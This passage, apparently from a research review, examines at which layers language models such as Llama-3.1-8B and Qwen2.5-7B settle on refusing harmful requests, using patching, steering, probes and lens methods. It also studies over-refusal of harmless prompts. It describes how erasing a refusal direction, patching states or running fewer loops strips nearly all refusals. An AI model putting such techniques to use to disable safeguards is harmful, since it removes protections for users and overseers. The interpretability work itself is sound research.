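In the first row, RES is $\log(e^1 + e^0) - \log(e^2 + e^1)$, or -1.0. The MLP raises RES by 4.0 on the harmful prompt and by 0.5 on the harmless one, so its harm-selective writing is 3.5. If it had raised RES by 4.0 on both, its harm-selective writing would have been 0, even though refusal words would have become much more likely in both cases.

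To study recognition, Weng and colleagues trained probes on the additions themselves. They used 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, 70 for training and 30 for testing. The wording in each pair was closely matched, so the probes could rely less on the stylistic cues that may have helped the 2024 classifiers. They tested 18 base models and their instruct versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Averaged over layers, harm was easier to detect from attention's additions than from the MLPs' in all 36 models. The gap was largest in the early layers.

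An addition can carry information that the residual stream already holds, so they also measured how much each one improved a probe on the stream itself:

$$\delta_\ell^A = \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell], \qquad \delta_\ell^M = \text{AUC}[x_{\ell+1}] - \text{AUC}[x_\ell^{\text{attn}}]$$

Attention produced gains, mostly in the early layers. The MLPs' gains were close to zero or slightly negative.

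The transformer's design partly explains this. In the instruct models, the measurements come from the answer boundary, where the stream starts out as a template marker, so attention has to be the first source of any harm signal. But the design doesn't explain why the MLPs add so little by this measure, since they could have combined scattered hints of harm into a clearer signal.

Attention's lead over the MLPs is largest in the early layers, but harm is not always easiest to read there. Weng and colleagues picked the attention layers with the best probe scores, which were layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 18 to 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and the last two of 40 in Qwen3-14B.

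In contrast, when writing scores were summed over layers, the MLPs' harm-selective writing exceeded attention's in all 18 instruct models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sums were 12.32 for the MLPs and -0.05 for attention. In the median instruct model, 64% of the positive MLP writing came from the last quarter of the network.

### Patching attention and restoring the MLPs

Finding two separate patterns does not show that one leads to the other, so Weng and colleagues tested the link by combining two kinds of patch in an experiment on 100 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests.

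The researchers run the model on the harmless request of a pair and, at the answer boundary, replace the attention additions in a few upstream layers with those from its harmful counterpart. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the final RES rises. They then repeat the replacement while holding the MLP additions in a few downstream layers at their values from the original harmless run. If the attention patch acts through those MLPs, most of the rise should disappear.

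With $S_{\text{clean}}$, $S_P$ and $S_{P+D}$ as the final RES in the untouched run, the patched run and the patched run with restored MLPs, the share of the effect that the restoration removes is

$$\frac{B}{T} = \frac{S_P - S_{P+D}}{S_P - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

If patching raised the score from -4 to 2 and restoring the MLPs lowered it to -2, the share would be 4/6, or 67%. They also ran the experiment in reverse, placing attention additions from a harmless request into a harmful one.

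As a control, they restored the same number of MLPs at randomly chosen layers downstream of the patch. The results with reasoning turned off were:

| Model | Attention patch | Removed by the selected MLPs | Removed by random MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
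| Gemma 4 12B | harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

The written answers changed too. Qwen3-8B refused 11 of the 100 harmless requests in the untouched run, 39 after the attention patch and 14 after the restoration. For Gemma 4 12B the counts were 14, 58 and 16.

Qwen3.5-9B was an exception. Restoring its selected MLPs removed only 19% and 11% of the effect in the two directions, and the attention patch did not change how many harmless requests the model refused. Most of the effect must therefore reach the output by another route, perhaps through later attention steps or MLPs outside the selected set.

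In a separate control, Weng and colleagues restored either the MLP additions or the attention additions at the same downstream layers, using 50 pairs that had not been used to choose the layers. Restoring MLPs removed 27% to 83% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. Restoring attention removed at most 19%, and in two of the three models it made the effect larger. This supports the claim that the effect runs mainly through MLPs.

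The random-layer control gives weaker support to the claim about which MLPs matter. The selected layers did better than the random ones every time, but by only 2 to 15 percentage points in Llama and Gemma. The control used just one random set per model, and three of the five random layers in Llama were among the selected ones.

The experiment supports a path from attention to MLPs, but the MLPs it tested lie closer to the middle of the network than to the end. The selection rule picked the first sustained run of refusal writing after the attention layers, not the strongest. That run was layers 14 to 18 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 21 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and 32 to 35 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. These layers span relative depths of 0.45 to 0.74, so none is in the last quarter, where the writing scores are highest.

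Qwen3-8B allows a rough comparison between the two regions because its random set happened to be layers 32, 33 and 35 (the final layer). Restoring these late MLPs removed 30% of the effect, less than half as much as restoring the three earlier ones. The comparison somewhat favors the earlier layers, because restoring an MLP at layer 21 also changes the input to every later layer, while restoring one at layer 35 changes only that layer's own contribution. Even so, much of the late MLPs' output seems to have depended on the output of the earlier ones.

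### Whether late writing means late deciding

The writing scores have a property that makes late layers likely to score high. Each score is a difference between consecutive readings, so when they are added up over all attention and MLP steps, everything cancels except the first and last readings. At the answer boundary, the first reading is the same for every prompt, because the stream starts from the same template marker. What remains is the final gap between harmful and harmless prompts:

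$$\sum_\ell \left(\Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^A + \Delta\text{RWS}_\ell^M\right) = \overline{\text{RES}}_{\text{final, harmful}} - \overline{\text{RES}}_{\text{final, harmless}}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B this gap is 12.27. The model's output determines the size of the gap, and the lens determines only how much of it each layer receives. If a refusal were already determined by layer 16, but represented in a form that the lens could not decode into words, the score would assign almost none of the gap to layer 16 and would instead assign it to the later layers that turned the refusal into "sorry".

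Weng and colleagues acknowledge a related worry, that their word lists may capture a model's habits of phrasing as well as its refusal. To address it, they use three alternative pairs of lists. One takes its refusal tokens from Arditi and colleagues, which for these models means only the token "I". The other two come from each model's own answers to a separate set of prompts, from which they selected the three or eight tokens that most clearly distinguished the openings of refusals from those of helpful answers.

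They applied all four versions to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The MLPs wrote more than attention in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen3-8B with the eight-token lists, where attention led by 7.73 to 7.16. The final layer made the largest single MLP contribution in 11 of the 12 combinations.

They also built 16 control vocabularies from unrelated tokens to check whether late MLPs make large changes to everything. In the instruct models, the MLPs' positive writing toward refusal was typically 4.2 times as large as their writing toward the control words, while the ratio for attention was 1.6.

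These checks make it unlikely that the pattern depends on a poor choice of words, or that the late MLPs push all words about equally. But they don't separate deciding to refuse from wording the refusal, since every version of the score uses the same unembedding matrix. If anything, the peak in the final layer favors the wording explanation, because no later layer can use what the final MLP adds, so it directly affects only the choice of the next token. A sharper control would apply the same score to a choice that the model makes early but that is unrelated to safety, such as which language to answer in. If the final MLP dominated there too, its dominance in refusals would be weak evidence about where the model decides.

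The late concentration may also be partly a feature of the chat format. Weng and colleagues replaced the chat template with plain text that ended in "Assistant response:". If positive MLP writing were spread evenly over the layers, the last quarter of the network would supply about 25% of it. With the plain-text prompt, that quarter supplied 79% in Qwen2.5-7B and 61% in Gemma 3 12B, but only 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, 22% in Qwen3.5-9B and 15% in Gemma 4 12B. In the three models below 25%, the largest contribution moved to relative depths of about 0.6.

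Recurrent-depth models offer evidence that does not rely on word lists. They run the same block of layers repeatedly, and the operator can choose how many times. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, studied Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally makes four passes. After one pass, a probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four. The refusal rate on harmful requests exceeded the rate on harmless ones by 0.13 when the model answered after one pass, 0.64 after two and 0.83 after four.

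Harm was thus readable well before the model could act on it, as the two-stage account predicts. But the model does many things badly when it stops after one pass. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 31%, compared with 78% at full depth. The refusal difference also reached more than three-quarters of its full size after two passes, so refusal in this model developed more in the middle of the computation than at the end. Stopping early, like using the lens, also cannot distinguish a model that has not yet decided to refuse from one that has decided but cannot yet produce the words.

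A test of commitment avoids that weakness. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama-3.1-8B had committed to refusing by layer 16, though most of its refusal writing in the chat format comes later. Sarvam-30B, the 19-layer model in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, shows a similar pattern. Steering with the harm direction has much less effect after layers 11 and 12, while the change that accompanies refusal is largest at the last layer. In both models, the late layers seem to put into words an outcome that the middle layers had largely fixed. Qwen2.5-7B may work differently. At the layer Reblitz-Richardson tested, removing evidence of harm still lowered the refusal measure and adding evidence still raised it, so later layers could still affect whether the model refuses as well as how.

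## The view that no single layer decides

The middle-layer and two-stage accounts tie refusal to particular ranges of layers. A third account holds that a refusal is the sum of many small contributions from different layers, so no single layer decides it. On this account, the mix of contributions also changes with the kind of request.

### Why changing one attention head rarely changes the outcome

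Some of the best evidence comes from failed attempts to find a component that controls refusal. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied over-refusal of harmless tasks that contain alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". They paired a prompt that the model refused with one that it answered, then copied the output of a single attention head, at the last token, from the answered run into the refused one. If that head controlled refusal, the model should have stopped refusing.

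Of the 15 heads tested, the three strongest each flipped only 3 of 49 over-refusals (6%), and none flipped any of 10 refusals of harmful requests. The result for harmful requests is weak evidence on its own, because a head with a true flip rate of 6% would produce no flips in ten attempts more than half the time. But the flip rate for over-refusals is low enough to rule out any of these heads as a bottleneck for over-refusal in general.

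In the same model, steering layer 30 alone cut over-refusal from 55% to about 18%. This may be compatible with the patching result, even though one of the three strongest heads is in layer 30, because the two interventions change very different amounts of the model's state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one head supplies one of 1,024 attention contributions to the residual stream. Steering changes the stream itself, which by layer 30 holds the sum of everything the earlier layers have added.

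Suppose that a model refuses whenever a refusal score is above 0. Forty components each add 0.1 and others subtract a total of 2, so the score is 2. (The patching measure that Nguyen and colleagues use allows for such opposing components, giving a negative value to any whose removal would promote refusal.) Replacing one of the forty lowers the score to 1.9, and the model still refuses. Steering that subtracts 3 at layer 30 lowers it to -1, and the model answers, even though no component in layer 30 contributed more than 0.1. If a request scored only 0.05, changing a single head would make the model answer, which could explain the 3 cases out of 49.

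The steering result therefore doesn't show that the model decides at layer 30. That layer is at a relative depth of 0.97, with only one layer after it, so steering there acts almost directly on the choice of words. Maskey and colleagues also report that steering several middle and late layers together worked better than steering layer 30 alone, which fits the view that many layers contribute to refusal.

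Their search for a responsible component left a large gap, though, because it covered only attention heads. Weng and colleagues attribute most refusal writing to the MLPs, and Zong and colleagues found that MLP weights transferred far more refusals than attention weights. A single MLP could matter a great deal even if no attention head does.

### Redundancy

Small contributions are one reason why changing a single component may do nothing. Another is redundancy, where the model has more contributors than it needs. Suppose that three layers each add 2 to a refusal score and that the model refuses when the total is above 3:

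| Layers that contribute | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | Refuses |
| Any two | 4 | Refuses |
| Any one | 2 | Answers |

The layers together produce the whole refusal, but removing any one layer's contribution changes nothing. A researcher who tested them one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

Some features that contribute to refusal may be inactive in a normal run. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) studied refusal with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. It found backup features that stay dormant unless earlier features are suppressed, which Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) describe as "hydra" features in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Measurements of an undisturbed model would miss these backups.

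A July 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' work concluded that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is redundant across layers. Arditi and colleagues had taken one direction from a single layer and erased it throughout the network. The replication repeated this method and also tested a version that erased a separate harmful-minus-harmless direction at each of the 32 layers. Both methods eliminated nearly all refusals on 100 harmful requests. So did a version that spared layer 12, the source of the single direction, and the replication took this to mean that no single layer is necessary.

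But leaving layer 12 untouched doesn't preserve its contribution, because the residual stream carries that contribution to layer 13, where the experiment erases a direction that is probably very similar. The result therefore can't show whether the other layers would have produced a refusal without layer 12.

A better test of redundancy would disturb one layer and leave the rest alone. Arditi and colleagues came close to this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an earlier model in the same family. They subtracted the direction at layer 12 only, and refusals fell to 1%. If later layers held enough independent evidence of harm to produce a refusal, many refusals should have survived. The subtraction may have been large enough to overwhelm the other contributions, so redundancy across layers remains plausible, but current evidence does not establish it.

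### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as questions they can't answer. If these refusals depend on different components, a depth measured on harmful requests may not apply to them.

Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models* that refusal needs more than one dimension. Their evidence was that, in six small models, harmful and harmless requests formed clearer clusters under two nonlinear mapping methods than under a linear one. This is weak evidence, because those methods tend to exaggerate clusters and the study compared types of request, not refusals with answers.

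Joad and colleagues made a more direct comparison by computing a separate direction for each of 11 categories in three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The categories included crime, hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Directions from different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Directions estimated from different prompts in the same category usually had a similarity above 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling noise.

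Yet adding any of these directions had much the same effect on whether a model refused. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, each of the 11 made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The directions differed more in how they made the model word its refusals. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led Gemma to cite its limits as an AI in every refusal, while the direction from requests for help with crimes mostly led it to cite safety or ethics. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the wording followed the category less closely.

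Erasing directions separated the categories better than adding them did. Joad and colleagues erased each direction in each model and measured how many refusals disappeared from a common pool of prompts. In 27 of the 33 combinations of direction and model, fewer than a quarter of the refusals disappeared. Erasing a direction computed from all 11 categories together removed about 70% to 87%. They conclude that the categories share a core of features, supplemented by category-specific ones.

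This only partly supports the view that no single layer decides. The refusals have different components, but an intervention at one layer near the middle could produce any of them, so they must share part of the path from that layer to the output.

Over-refusals vary in a similar way, at least in one model. Maskey and colleagues computed refusal directions separately for tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single best direction captured 80% of the set of directions for harmful refusals but 47% of the set for over-refusals. The gap was just 4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B.

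None of these results shows that different refusals form at different depths. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, looked for such a difference in Gemma-2-9B-IT, which has 42 layers. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. They picked out features associated with each kind, erased them at one of three layers, and had another language model grade how far each answer complied, on a scale from 0 to 5. The table shows how much the grade rose when they erased the features that matched the request:

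| Kind of request | Layer 9 (depth 0.22) | Layer 20 (0.49) | Layer 31 (0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| About the model itself | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The harm features had almost no effect at layer 9 and a clear one at layer 20, while the self-reference features already had some effect at layer 9. At layer 20, each set mainly affected one kind of refusal. Erasing the harm features lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Erasing the self-reference features lowered refusals of questions about the model to 35% and refusals of harmful requests only to 95%.

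The separation had weakened by layer 31, where erasing the harm features also raised compliance on questions about the model by 0.65. The leading harm features at that layer concern apologies and warnings, so by that depth the two kinds of refusal may share the components that produce their wording.

The claim that the two kinds start at different depths is tentative. Khindkar and Povarova used at most 20 test prompts per kind in this experiment and sampled 3 of the 42 layers. The self-reference effect at layer 20 has a 95% interval from -0.15 to 0.55, so it could be zero, and the effect at layer 9 is not much larger.

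Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, studied a third kind of refusal, in which a model declines a factual question instead of making up an answer. Probes on the last prompt token predicted which of the two a model would do. Their accuracy peaked after the last of 28 layers in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, and after layer 19 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. The probes beat the best predictor using only information about the question by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma. In Llama the margin was 2.2 points, which is within the noise.

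These peaks come later than the middle layers where steering works well for harmful requests, but the peak in Qwen seems to reflect wording. Qwen's refusals nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe's direction corresponded to forms of the word "as". When Kazei pushed the state along that direction after the last layer, the model gave a refusal-style opening to almost every question it had previously answered wrongly, but only 30% of these responses became refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state produced refusals at about the same rate. The final state determined the first word, but whether the model refused depended on what it wrote next.

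Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety may also share late components. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a direction common to both. The attention heads most aligned with it were at relative depths of 0.80 or more in its Llama and Qwen models, but between 0.12 and 0.60 in its Gemma model.

### Restoring a refusal takes several token positions

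In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether turning refusal on takes more intervention than turning it off, which it shouldn't if refusal works like a switch. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ordinary multiple-choice questions with two prompts. One asked the model to answer A or B. The other asked the same question but told the model to withhold the answer for safety reasons and print "REFUSE". The model was therefore refusing because it was explicitly told to, not because it had judged a request to be harmful.

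Turning the refusal off was easy. Copying the internal state at the last token position from the answering run into the refusing run, at layer 22 or 26 of 28, made the model give the correct letter every time, although half of the outputs also contained refusal words. The reverse was harder. These are the results of copying states from the refusing run into the answering run at layer 16, a relative depth of 0.59:

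| Positions copied | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | 50% | 0% |
| Last two | 17% | 66% |
| Last three | 0% | 84% |
| Last four | 100% | 0% |

It took copying at least two positions to restore any refusals. Copying three worked best, all of them holding template tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, and adding a fourth undid the effect completely. Liu and colleagues treat this as interference between positions without explaining it further, but it shows that the effect depends on which positions are copied as well as how many.

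Two controls suggest that refusal isn't harder to restore merely because "REFUSE" is a longer output than a single letter. When the second prompt told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing, one position was enough in both directions. When that prompt instead prescribed a whole sentence beginning with the wrong letter, one position was still enough to restore the sentence in every case.

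Liu and colleagues also tried copying smaller parts of the state at the same three positions. Copying a single head's output, all the attention output or all the MLP output at layer 16 had no effect in either direction. As with steering at layer 30 of Llama, the full state contains what every earlier layer added, while an attention or MLP output is only what one layer adds.

This is good evidence that an instructed refusal does not depend on one token position or one component, but much weaker evidence that it does not depend on one layer. All three positions came from the same layer, and copying them at that layer produced a refusal 84% of the time. The effect of such patches on the written answer also depends on the model, since one-position patches no longer changed it in the 14-billion-parameter version.

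### How a distributed process can still settle at one depth

Someone who believes that models commit to refusing at a particular depth can accept nearly all of this. In an election no single voter decides, but there is a point in the count after which the remaining votes can't change the result. A network could work in the same way. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the contributions to refusal up to layer $k$, and let $R_k$ be the most that the remaining layers could add or subtract. If a final sum above 0 means refusal, the outcome is fixed once

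$$|S_k| > R_k$$

Suppose a model refuses when the contributions of its ten layers add up to more than 0. Each layer can contribute anything from -1 to 1, and the first six all contribute 1. The last four can lower the total only to 2, so the model will refuse whatever they do. After five layers, the other five could still have cancelled the lead. The outcome therefore becomes fixed at the sixth layer, although that layer contributed no more than each of the five before it. Real layers don't contribute independently, because each one computes its contribution from the output of earlier layers, so later layers may reinforce an early lead or work against it.

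Changing the state at successive depths can find such a point. Removing components one at a time can't, because it measures the size of each contribution and not whether the outcome can still change. Liu and colleagues changed states in Qwen2.5-7B using 66 pairs of prompts built around more natural harmful requests, mostly for speeches and social media threads. Copying states from the refusing run restored refusal in 45% of cases at layer 16, 2% at layer 22 and none at layer 26. Copying therefore lost most of its ability to restore refusal between relative depths of 0.59 and 0.81.

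However, the outcome was fixed in only one direction, since copying states the other way at layer 26 still made the model answer in 59% of cases. Copying at late layers may also have failed to restore refusal simply because a state copied so close to the output determines only the next word, after which the model continues from a context that still favors answering.

Llama-3.1-8B is a clearer example of a distributed process with a point of commitment. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that its refusal draws on roughly eight dimensions of broadly moral content, compared with about one, specific to harm, in OLMo-3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. Llama still committed earliest of the three, so drawing on more dimensions does not seem to prevent a model from committing. It was not clearly different from OLMo at layer 12 but had committed by layer 16, which places the change between relative depths of 0.39 and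 0.52. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that breadth may even predict how reversible a refusal is, though with so few models this is only a hypothesis.

OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are better cases for the view that no single layer decides, because neither had committed to refusing or complying at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson tested it. They may commit at a later layer, or the outcome may remain undecided throughout the first pass, as it could in a model like Sarvam-30B, which assembles part of its refusal while writing the answer.

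## Whether different measuring tools give the same depth for the same model

The evidence for the three views comes from different models and different tools, so either could explain a disagreement about depth. We can separate the two causes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, because several research groups have studied each model with different methods.

Three more studies add measurements missing from the comparison. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, 2025) computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at every layer of both models and kept the one whose removal left the fewest refusals. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, 2026) added such a direction about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model and measured how often the model then refused harmless requests. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues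 (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 2026) used the tuned lens to follow the first word of a refusal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

### Llama-3.1-8B

The relative depths here are layer numbers divided by 31. Some of the papers count layers from 1, and renumbering those layers from 0 would lower their depths by 0.03.

| Tool | What it located | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
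| Steering (Armstrong and colleagues) | Share of harmless requests refused after adding a direction | 8 (100%), 16 (100%), 24 (6%) | 0.26, 0.52, 0.77 |
| Erasing a direction (Yeo and colleagues) | Direction with the most effect on refusal | 11 | 0.35 |
| Erasing a direction (Reblitz-Richardson) | Direction with the most effect on refusal | 13 | 0.42 |
| Tuned lens (Epifantsev and colleagues) | "I", as in "I cannot", gains probability | 11 to 25 | 0.35 to 0.81 |
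| Patching (Reblitz-Richardson) | Removing evidence of harm stops lowering refusal | between 14 and 16 | 0.45 to 0.52 |
| Logit lens (Weng and colleagues) | First sustained run of refusal writing by MLPs | 14 to 18 | 0.45 to 0.58 |
| Probe (Howard and colleagues) | Best prediction of whether the model will refuse | 24 | 0.77 |
| Logit lens (Weng and colleagues) | Largest single MLP contribution, with most word lists | 31 | 1.00 |

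The measured depths span most of the network, but the four searches for the best direction all gave layers between 11 and 13. Yeo and colleagues chose layer 11, where Epifantsev and colleagues also report a peak. The July 2026 replication of Arditi and colleagues' work took its direction from layer 12, and Reblitz-Richardson got the strongest effect from layer 13. The searches used different prompts, and Epifantsev and colleagues contrasted refused requests with answered ones, while the others contrasted harmful requests with harmless ones. Their close agreement despite these differences suggests that the 20-layer gap between the best direction and the largest MLP contribution comes from the choice of tool rather than noise.

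Arditi and colleagues left the last fifth of the network out of their search, so they could have missed better directions there. Yeo and colleagues compared all the layers and still selected layer 11 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 in Qwen2.5-7B. These two models may also have effective directions in late layers, but the exclusion doesn't explain why the best ones come from the middle.

Most of the readings for Llama-3.1-8B fit into one sequence. By layers 11 to 13, the state contains a direction that later layers readily turn into a refusal, and the probability of "I" starts to rise. Somewhere between layers 14 and 16, removing the evidence of harm stops making a difference. The probability of "I" keeps rising until about layer 25, and the last MLP contributes most to the choice of word. A model could go through all these stages in a single pass, so a paper that reports layer 11 and one that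 reports layer 31 could both be right.

### Qwen2.5-7B

Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so the divisor is 27.

| Tool | What it located | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering (Armstrong and colleagues) | Share of harmless requests refused after adding a direction | 7 (0%), 14 (100%), 21 (100%) | 0.26, 0.52, 0.78 |
| Erasing a direction (Yeo and colleagues; Reblitz-Richardson) | Direction with the most effect on refusal | 14 | 0.52 |
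| Patching (Reblitz-Richardson) | Evidence of harm still moves refusal both ways | 14 | 0.52 |
| Patching (Liu and colleagues) | Share of refusals restored by copying states | 16 (45%), 22 (2%) | 0.59, 0.81 |
| Probe (Howard and colleagues) | Best prediction of whether the model will refuse | 22 | 0.81 |
| Logit lens (Howard and colleagues) | "Sorry" first becomes the leading candidate | 22 to 23 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

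The readings come in much the same order as in Llama, with the best direction in the middle and the refusal words late, but the distances between them differ. The best direction comes later than in Llama, at 0.52 instead of 0.35 to 0.42, while the best probe is at nearly the same depth in both models. Adding a fixed amount to one tool's depth therefore won't give another tool's depth in every model.

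### What the two lens studies recorded

Howard and colleagues tracked a second word besides "sorry" in the 17 Qwen2.5-7B refusals they read with the logit lens. All 17 open with "I'm sorry, but I", and the seventh token, which starts the second word, is "cannot", "can" (from "can't") or "don" (from "don't"). They took each reading just before the model wrote the word.

In the ten refusals plotted layer by layer, "sorry" always took the lead at layer 22 or 23. The layer varied far more for the seventh token, which in nine of the ten first took the lead between layers 19 and 27, or relative depths of 0.70 and 1.

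The seventh token is a useful check on the logit lens. By then the model has already written "I'm sorry, but I", so there is little doubt that it is refusing. Yet the word that completes the refusal sometimes didn't lead until the last layer. The late competition was probably in part between "cannot", "can" and "don", which all lead to a refusal. A late lead in the logit lens can therefore reflect a choice of wording after the model has decided to refuse. This fits the caution from Howard and colleagues that their readings do not identify a causal decision point.

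There is other evidence that models decide to refuse before they write the refusal. A probe on the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.993 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.996 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Epifantsev and colleagues used less clear-cut requests. They took a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, removed the answer options, and put each question to Llama-3.1-8B ten times. "I" was the first word of 99.5% of the refusals and 1.7% of the other answers, so the probability of "I" as the first word works well as a refusal score for this model.

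The researchers trained a tuned lens on these open-ended prompts and read it at the last prompt token. For questions that Llama refused at least six times out of ten, the probability of "I" rose gradually from layer 11 to layer 25. It stayed lower for questions that Llama never refused.

In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the corresponding rise runs from layer 16 to layer 35, or from 0.46 of the model's depth to its end. One passage in the paper gives layer 11 as the start for both models, but its summary of the layer ranges gives 16 for Qwen3-8B. The refusal direction again peaks at the layer where the rise starts. The Qwen3-8B results are much weaker, however. The model refused in only 375 of 29,344 sampled answers, and its states had almost no similarity to the refusal direction even on questions that it refused.

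The study also tests a choice unrelated to safety, which is close to the control that the refusal writing scores lack. When the prompt included the options again and told the models to reply with a single letter, both almost always answered. The probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen3-8B, so the tuned lens does not make every choice look late or gradual.

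A single refusal may still form abruptly, because the curves are averages over many questions. Suppose that ten questions each jump from no chance of refusal to certain refusal, one at each layer from 11 to 20. The average would then rise by a steady 0.1 per layer. The narrow range for the answer letters suggests that they take the lead at about the same layer for every question. The layer at which refusal forms may vary more from one question to the next.

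In Llama, layers well past the jump in the letter's probability still support the letter and hold down the refusal, at least modestly, so the jump is not a point of commitment either. Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letters, at roughly layers 24 to 31. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, the same intervention did not bring refusal back.

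### Why the numbers differ

Some of the differences come from which event a paper reports. Suppose the probability of "I" is 0.05 at layer 11, 0.2 at layer 16, 0.45 at layer 20 and 0.8 from layer 25 on, and that the most probable other word has 0.3 until layer 20 and less after that. One researcher could report layer 11, where the rise starts. Another could report the layer where "I" becomes the most probable word, which is no later than layer 20, and a third could report layer 25, where the rise ends. Epifantsev and colleagues report the start and end of a rise, while Howard and colleagues report when a word becomes the most probable, so their numbers would differ even for identical curves.

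The measured depth also depends on which word is tracked. Yeo and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B and looked for the most common top-ranked words at each layer. On harmful requests they found "cannot" in the early layers and "I" in the later ones, although the model writes "I" first. A score based only on "I" would therefore place the refusal at a later layer than one that includes "cannot".

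A lens reading also depends on the model being about to write the refusal. Yeo and colleagues trained a version of Llama to begin every answer by stating the user's intent. At the end of the prompt, the lens's top words for the original model were "cannot" or "I" for harmful requests and "Here" for harmless ones. For the retrained model, they were words like "first" and "the" for both. The retrained model still refused harmful requests, and its states around layer 11 still clearly separated them from harmless ones. But it refused later in the answer, so a lens reading at the end of the prompt could not detect the refusal.

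Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens can misread early layers, which may make its depth estimates too late. It is unclear how much this matters for refusal, because these studies didn't run both lenses on the same refusals. The tuned lens showed refusal starting early in Llama, and the logit lens showed it taking the lead late in Qwen2.5-7B, so the difference could come from the lens, the model or both. In Llama, even the logit lens showed "cannot" in early layers. The tuned lens can make estimates too early, because its training data included refusals and its translators may have learned to supply the "I" themselves.

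A probe trained to predict refusal can do well by detecting harm or alarming vocabulary, because the requests a model refuses are mostly harmful. The layer where the probe predicts best may then be the one where these features are easiest to detect.

Choosing a best layer also adds noise, because many layers may score almost the same. Howard and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize ten categories of harm, and its score improved by only 0.034 from the first layer to the best one, layer 22. The 95% interval for the score at layer 22 is 0.022 wide (0.926 to 0.948). With differences this small, another sample of prompts could easily have favored a different layer. Howard and colleagues chose the layer on separate validation prompts. Researchers who choose it on the same prompts they use to report its performance will also overestimate that performance.

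Armstrong and colleagues report the highest refusal rate across five steering strengths, which could inflate their figures in the same way. But this can't explain a difference as large as 100% versus 6%.

Steering raises a different problem, since it measures what later layers can still use. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a direction at layer 7 had no effect, although the same method worked at layers 14 and 21. The failure at layer 7 can't mean that the outcome was already fixed, because steering could still change it at layer 14. More likely, the later layers could not use the signal in the form it had at layer 7. The failure at layer 24 of Llama is therefore ambiguous. The outcome may have been fixed by then, or the remaining layers may no longer respond to the direction at that layer.

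Steering away from refusal can work in Llama's late layers. Maskey and colleagues sharply reduced over-refusal in the same model by steering at layer 30. They started from harmless requests that the model was refusing, which may have been close to the boundary between refusing and complying, while Armstrong and colleagues had to push ordinary harmless requests all the way across it. A steering test's result depends on how far the request is from that boundary as well as on the layer.

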